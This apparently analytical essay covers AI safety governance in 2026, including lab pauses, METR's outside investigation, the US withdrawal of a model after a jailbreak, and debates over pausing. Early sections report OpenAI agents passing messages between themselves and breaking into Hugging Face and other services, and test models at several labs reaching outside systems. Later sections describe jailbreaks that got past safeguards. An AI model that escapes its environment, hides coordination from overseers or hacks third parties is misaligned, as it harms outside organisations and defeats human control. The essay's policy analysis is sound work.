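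By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, and told the public the next day.

OpenAI had handled a minor version of the problem a few days before the attack. It treated the incident as a security problem in one service, without realising that agents were using the service to communicate, and this misunderstanding limited what it could learn. The knowledge existed at OpenAI, but the people who needed it didn't have it. The Manchester police, by contrast, knew that their duty officer was overloaded and failed to act.

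OpenAI's response after 20 July was much more forceful. It stopped models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a figure. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

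One of the new rules could give staff regular practice in stopping work. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that set it off. Staff will therefore make many small decisions of this kind without having to ask the chief executive each time. But stopping one experiment for an afternoon is much easier than stopping the company's largest training run.

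### Six days on the premises

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for investigating this kind of incident. As The Decoder reported, METR wanted companies to log such cases systematically and let outsiders examine the worst ones. Its investigators arrived at OpenAI the next evening.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out missing data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and the scope excluded how OpenAI had run its own investigation and what it planned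 to fix. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general terms of the work.

METR acknowledged another limitation. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It called the exercise "an excellent precedent". METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page technical report, according to Fortune (2026).

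Other labs also disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had reached the real systems of outside organisations. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, explained that a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a similar error by a testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported.

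Anthropic's incidents are some evidence against the view that its reports had prepared it. METR had recommended better incident tracking in October 2025. Nine months later, and nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic was finding incidents by searching old records. Anthropic had mostly practiced judging how dangerous a model was, but the immediate fault this time was a test environment with an open connection.

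### Did the earlier practice help?

The most direct evidence that an earlier safety decision served as a precedent comes from OpenAI. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached a lower threshold in biology, and adds, "We are applying the same principle here." OpenAI was citing an earlier, less serious decision as a reason for a later one.

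However, a company has an interest in presenting its decisions as consistent, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been reason enough for caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on its own model over such a danger. The slowdown was short, and OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

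The practice of outside review carried over more clearly. For Anthropic's pilot, METR had worked out how to handle secret evidence and how to tell readers whether the company had removed anything important. It used the same approach at OpenAI, under far more pressure. Because much of the skill belonged to METR, a lab that had never commissioned such a review could benefit from another lab's practice, but the whole industry now depends heavily on one small organisation.

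Anthropic also followed OpenAI's example. About two weeks after METR published its investigation, TechFeed reported that Anthropic had formally asked METR to investigate its own incidents. Advocates of practice decisions hope for this kind of imitation. But Anthropic had other reasons to invite an investigation, since it had worked with METR on risk reports for longer than OpenAI had, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

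Embedded evaluators also began with a small trial, METR's three-week stay at Anthropic, which METR described in March 2026. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that they have since begun work. METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had given outsiders enough access to publish something its critics could use against it. But the evaluators' role is to assess and report, and Anthropic still decides what to train.

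### Three dismissals

Outside reviewers depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

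The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. In August METR had thanked OpenAI's staff for making time to answer its questions and collect data during an unusually busy period. The cooperation also produced a three-week test of OpenAI's internal controls. METR published the results on 22 October, though the testers may have finished before the dismissals. OpenAI and METR had practised what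 the company would show to outsiders, but they had evidently not settled what an individual employee could tell outsiders, or at least not clearly enough to prevent this dispute.

### Two weeks and six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two steps that no incident had forced it to take. The first is an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any new model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones. The second is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

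In February Anthropic argued that one company pausing on its own could make the world less safe, but nine months later it was delaying its own training unilaterally. Amodei still rejects stopping AI development but now thinks it should slow down. The delay is also compatible with version 3 of the company's policy, which promises restraint while the company is ahead. The delay suggests that Anthropic's willingness to hold back depends less on its written policy than on its competitive position and its leaders' judgement at the time.

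The waiting period is probably a small burden for Anthropic, which can still sell the model during the two weeks. If a lab finished such a model every two months, a 14-day wait would let it use its newest model in research about three quarters of the time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the same lab could then hardly ever use its newest model to build the next one. A company that accepted this alone would give its rivals a large advantage, so it makes sense for Anthropic to try the short wait itself and ask for a law that imposes the long one on everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

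The six-week delay to pretraining is a larger sacrifice. Amodei considers it "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would give up nearly half of it. In return, The Straits Times reports, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new ones.

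Investors did not seem alarmed. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share sale, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A single morning's price can move for many reasons, but shareholders did not rush to sell, even though they would bear much of the loss if Anthropic fell behind.

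Outsiders also can't easily check whether the delay was a sacrifice at all. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the discussion forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could help if Anthropic let them publish its original training schedule.

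OpenAI responded the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a proposal for the whole industry rather than a waiting period of OpenAI's own. According to Siddiqui, Altman had told his staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. The two companies have slowed down separately and have both called for common rules, but they have not yet paused together.

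The announcement is less than a week old, so it is too early to know whether any rival will copy the waiting period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that setting an example this way is worth the downsides. Amodei believes Anthropic has more influence when it leads the field, but concedes that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks rivals will copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards, and that those safeguards are still far from adequate.

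Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if its security and safety work is not good enough by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay, because the company would be choosing it after learning how far its rivals had advanced in the meantime.

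## What precedents have governments set with frontier AI models?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic could not lift this restriction at will, as it can its 14-day waiting period. The US government improvised the decision, even though American and British officials had been testing models before release for nearly two years, which looks like preparation for this kind of decision.

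### Testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, and that autumn the two jointly tested the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases.

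Later, in 2025, CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This comes close to a practice decision, because a government found a fault in a real product and the company changed it.

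In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) described them as creating a practical checkpoint for new models, though not a legal one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier labs. CAISI also had no power to stop a release. Its staff practised finding and reporting faults, but nobody practised deciding whether a fault was serious enough to keep a model off the market.

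### Three joint exercises

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise that November, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept, meant to begin working out how countries should test a model together.

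The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the network is now called. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The testers also found that when an AI system graded the answers, people still needed to check its work.

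The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute says the exercise aimed to establish common best practices for testing agents. The participants were more interested in problems with their testing methods than in any model's scores.

The network has therefore begun to standardise its testing. This helps because two governments that test the same model differently may disagree about whether it is dangerous. But these exercises were drills, and no model's release depended on them. They also didn't cover what happens after a bad result, such as which government would call the lab and what it would ask for. The United States helped lead the first exercise but isn't listed as a participant in the other two.

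### The order and the withdrawal

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make early testing more regular. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with the government's help. The same section of the order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

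On 8 June, the legal commentator J. Benton Heath argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Four days later, the government used its discretion far more forcefully.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive came three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The directive gave no specific details of the danger, and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

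The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government may have known something it did not share. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

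The US government and the British institute had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, still ordered the model's withdrawal three days after launch. After two years of practice, officials had a way to measure a model's safeguards but no agreed rule about how much failure should lead to a recall.

The government eased the controls in stages, first letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without saying what this meant. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

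Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless coding requests more often too.

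The episode was impressive as practice in withdrawing a model. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced that it was removing a model that, by the company's count, hundreds of millions of people used. This is the closest real case to the hypothetical lab's 24-hour shutdown, although customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online.

It also led the company to start work on a standard that both sides had lacked. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

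- how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might reasonably hesitate to adopt a scale that the company drafted after losing an argument about one jailbreak. But if they agree on a scale before the next dispute, they will at least be arguing about the same four criteria.

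### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners. The company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that each customer would need government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

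Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also tried to limit the precedent as it complied, saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The company can quote this statement if officials later argue that it accepted the arrangement without objection, but the government never agreed that the request was a one-off.

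OpenAI may not have been free to refuse. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that what had just happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. He can't show that the government would have punished a refusal, but OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its best models two weeks earlier, so it would have been reckless to assume that refusing was safe.

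### What could a later official cite?

An official who wants to stop a release in 2028 will have several precedents to cite. One is that the Commerce Department has treated access to an AI model as an export that it can forbid. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately notify a company that a particular activity requires a licence. It has often sent such notices to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Using one to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

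Officials also began to talk as if they were licensing models. CyberScoop reported that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This statement and the request to OpenAI support Conner's argument that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. But the evidence covers only two companies in one summer, and requests are weaker than a law that requires approval.

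The withdrawal may not legally contradict the June order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The order's promise not to create a licensing requirement covers only the section on the voluntary framework, and export-control law is a separate power. This makes the precedent more useful to a future administration, which could repeat the promise and still be able to use export controls.

The official could not cite a reason, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Giving a reason makes a commitment about other cases, as Schauer observed of judges. The government may think any successful jailbreak justifies a recall. Anthropic said that this standard would stop essentially all new models, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Or the standard may apply only to models with exceptional hacking ability, in which case most releases are safe from it. Labs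 preparing their next model can't tell which rule applies, and they would behave very differently under each.

Many people suspected a third explanation, that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed doubt that the model had seriously frightened officials and described the result as arbitrary licensing after the fact. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors".

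The GPT-5.6 request is some evidence that the government wasn't acting purely out of a vendetta against Anthropic, because it also held back Anthropic's main rival. But OpenAI got a request before launch, while Anthropic got an order after launch. Conner, one of the administration's sharpest critics, concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted similarly. If officials had an honest case, publishing their reasons would have helped them as much as Anthropic.

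The government has kept its later rules secret too. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but had still not published it in September. Large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers had mostly been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small developer could therefore break a rule that its larger competitors have read.

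Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They included the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government refused even though it had reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

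There is a good argument for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to fail a published test on purpose, and attackers might learn from it what to try. But that argument doesn't justify hiding how long a review may last, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis (Conner, 2026), points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. They also don't know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the improvised system could undo the planned one, because British testers need the same early access.

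The responses of the two companies are the best available test of legitimacy, since they lost sales. Anthropic obeyed at once and said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a process set out in law, but objected that this decision was neither transparent nor fair. OpenAI also complied and disliked the process. Both therefore accepted that a government may make such decisions but objected to how it made this one. Tyler found a similar pattern among Chicago residents who thought the police had treated them unfairly.

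Users abroad had less reason to accept the decision because they had no say in the American government. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

### Promises, a telephone line and a first investigation

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is a declaration with no legal force, as Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord's four layers of oversight binding. As it stands, a company that skipped an audit would lose only some reputation. The accord could still matter later, because a regulator that wants to require audits can point out that the companies have already said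 they would accept them.

An agreement to create a hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents wouldn't show whether the two governments would use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart, even though the two militaries had had a telephone link for about 15 years. Operators of the older link between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages around the clock. These drills keep the equipment working, but only a practice decision would show whether anyone will pick up and share something embarrassing. For example, one government could use the line to tell the other that an agent had escaped from a test and reached a foreign company, while the damage was still small.

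The European Union has binding powers but has not yet fully used them. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. The investigations would concern the agents that escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

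Other companies learn what a regulator takes seriously from its first case, so the choice matters beyond the two labs. The facts of these incidents are easier to establish because they are well documented and the labs disclosed them. Applying the law is harder because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could answer that developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and that the exemption no longer applies once an agent has entered an outsider's computer.

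If the Commission wins, it will establish that the Act covers models still in development, where some of the gravest dangers may first appear, but a loss would give developers a ruling to cite whenever a test goes wrong. The European Court of Justice built its authority on cases as small as a dispute over a three-dollar electricity bill, whereas the Commission would be starting with two of the world's most valuable AI companies. Unlike with the secret letter in June, the Commission would have to give reasons for a fine, and the companies could challenge it in court.

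| Measure | Kind | Could a company refuse? | Has the government published its reasons or rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the US and UK institutes | Practice, when it leads to real changes | Yes | Partly |
| Joint exercises of the international network | Drill | Not applicable | Yes |
| Executive order of 2 June | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Yes | The order, but not the framework |
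| Withdrawal of 12 June | Binding | No | No |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Voluntary in form | In theory | No |
| White House accord | Declaration | Yes | In outline |
| EU investigations | Binding, once opened | No | Not yet opened |

### What the bills would make permanent

Members of Congress have proposed replacing the improvised system with a statute. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

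Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most modest of the proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, making what happened to GPT-5.6 a general rule. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, similar to the arrangement Anthropic accepted voluntarily, but compulsory. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

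All three proposals would leave the decision with the department that withdrew Fable 5. Whether they would improve on what happened in June depends mainly on the procedure they set for using that power. Conner wants any restriction on a model to be temporary, public and subject to court review, and possibly to let Congress vote to overturn it. The companies have asked for some of the same things, so these should be easier to agree on.

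Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress approved it early in 2027, its main provisions would not apply until the second half of 2028. An official who had to withdraw a dangerous model before then would probably use the export-control letter again.

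## Could acting early make a later crisis harder to handle?

An institution that acts early may use up something it will need in a real crisis, such as its lead over competitors or the public's patience. In AI, the debate over this risk is mostly about pausing development, the most drastic decision a lab or government might practise.

### The case for pausing before it matters

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued for practice at pausing AI in a 2026 post, "AI pause: the case for ASAP". The post responds to people who want to pause AI eventually, but not yet. Some expect a pause to be more useful once researchers have better models to study. Others think society will tolerate only so much pausing, fear a backlash if a pause turns out to be unnecessary, or believe today's models aren't dangerous.

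Grace replied that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time and the danger grows meanwhile. A pause now would create the means to pause again. It would also show people who think technological progress is unstoppable that institutions can control it. She argued that if pausing may become the most important thing anyone does, people should have tried it before they need it.

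The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also wants an early pause, but mainly for other reasons. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The group thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

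Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that pausing made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

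Amodei's argument is a good one against expecting a 2023 pause to produce much safety research, but it leaves out the value of practicing a pause. Labs could have used a short pause that year to agree on what counts as pausing and work out how to check on one another, neither of which requires an advanced model. Some of that skill would probably have faded by 2026. The argument also gives no obvious point at which to stop waiting, since next year's models will be more informative than this year's. Anyone who wants to wait for better models should say in advance which ones would be good enough.

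### How much of a lead does practice use up?

Grace uses the term "pausing credit" for the idea that society can pause for only a few months in total and should save them for later. A lab that pauses alone does face a limit, because pausing uses up its lead. An international pause uses up no lead because everyone stops, though voters and politicians might still lose patience.

AI researcher Tom Davidson thinks a pause would be "plausibly" ten times as beneficial once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems it creates, which is a reason to wait. He was comparing an international pause now with one in two years, but the same figure can be applied to a lab deciding when to use up its lead over competitors.

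Suppose a lab has a lead of n weeks and plans to spend all of it on a pause just before the most dangerous stage. Let q be the chance that it actually pauses then, and r the value of an early week of pausing relative to a later one. If the lab waits, the pause is worth q × n on average. If it spends e weeks on an early practice pause, and this raises the chance of the later pause by d, the two pauses together are worth r × e + (q + d) × (n − e) on average. Practice is better when d is greater than e × (q − r) / (n − e).

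With Davidson's figure, r is 0.1. The table assumes that q is 30%.

| Lead | Early pause | Necessary rise in the chance of a later pause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1 week | 2 percentage points |
| 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 percentage points |
| 4 weeks | 1 week | 7 percentage points |

The last row is there because the lead may be short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it needs to use it.

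A week of practice is worthwhile even if it helps only a little, but six weeks would have to help a great deal. If q is below 10%, pausing early is better even without any value as practice, because the lab would probably never use the time it saved. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that a lost week stays lost and that the benefit grows in proportion to the time.

Delaying one activity also uses up less of a lead than stopping all of them. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If he is roughly right, the company gets practice at delaying work while losing little progress, but the delay is weaker evidence of restraint than losing six weeks of progress would be.

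The objection is therefore a decisive reason against long practice pauses by one lab, unless they make a later pause much more likely, but only a weak reason against short ones.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader argument against stopping alone in his post "Against SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback is for the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety at the last moment, which they can't do if they have already stopped.

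Mowshowitz considers the fallback Alexander's strongest point, but thinks reasonable steps towards a pause would probably help with both plans. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, dislikes the fallback itself. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who trust themselves build a dangerous technology quickly so that others don't get it first.

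Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a more limited unilateral pause. One lab stops its frontier training, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if its rivals don't stop too. The lab can define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It risks losing only the time the trial takes, so Alexander's objection is much weaker here.

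Irving also doubts that companies would be easier to persuade if they only had to promise to pause when others do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, and companies seldom do. His own plan has a similar weakness, because the lab must judge whether its rivals are following before it decides to resume. If a pause ends because nobody joined, rivals could also learn to wait out the next one. In the Beijing experiment on gradual stakes, groups that had failed usually failed again.

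### Preparing without slowing down

Some people want the means to slow AI development but don't want to use them yet. The employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for tools to slow development, not for a slowdown, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Until he learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he thought a forced slowdown would be premature but that preparation was already urgent.

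People disagree about whether preparation is needed. Some people quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog think the US government could make American companies slow down today with "essentially no further preparation". The June order against Anthropic supports this view, since the company complied the same day. But the order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and the officials who issued it could act quickly but had no agreed standard.

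In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but he expects governments to try to slow it down anyway. If nobody develops workable methods for this now, he argues, policymakers will use flawed ones later. This supports practising the methods on a small scale, even for someone who hopes never to need them.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

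A lab or government that pauses over a danger that never appears may find it harder to persuade people the next time. Researchers who study weather warnings have tested whether this happens in real emergencies.

In "False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

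Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings. Later surveys asked people directly. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship.

Studies of hurricanes have found that earlier false alarms have little effect on whether people evacuate. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found this when they surveyed people on the Carolina coast after hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. Officials had told people in South Carolina to leave, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. In a 1991 review of surveys from at least twelve hurricanes, Earl Baker found that people responded mainly to how exposed their area was and what officials told them to do.

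The difference may arise because people missed by a hurricane can still watch on television as it wrecks a town down the coast, so they can see that the danger was real. A tornado warning gives people minutes, and often they see nothing happen. An AI pause could easily look more like the tornado warning, especially if the lab keeps its evidence secret.

Even the tornado study doesn't suggest that one false alarm ruins the next warning, since it compares areas where people had received many warnings, and most people there presumably still took shelter. One unnecessary pause would probably do less damage than repeated ones. An institution can also avoid part of the problem by saying that a pause is practice. Staff who leave the building for a fire drill don't conclude that the alarm is broken, but they might if their manager had told them there was a fire.

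False alarms are thus a reason to limit how often a lab claims an emergency. They are a poor reason never to practise.

### What the pandemic left behind

The COVID-19 pandemic is a harsher test, because governments used emergency powers on a very large scale and then faced elections. At least 30 US states passed laws limiting public health authority between 2020 and March 2023, according to an analysis by *The Washington Post*. Some of these laws restricted mask mandates or school closures, and others made officials ask legislators before renewing an emergency order. In Ohio, legislators overrode the governor's veto in 2021 and gained the power to cancel health orders. Some states would therefore start the next pandemic with weaker powers than they had in 2020.

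Scientists and manufacturers, by contrast, became much faster at making vaccines. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Companies ran stages of testing at the same time, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, then set a target of producing a vaccine for the next new disease within 100 days.

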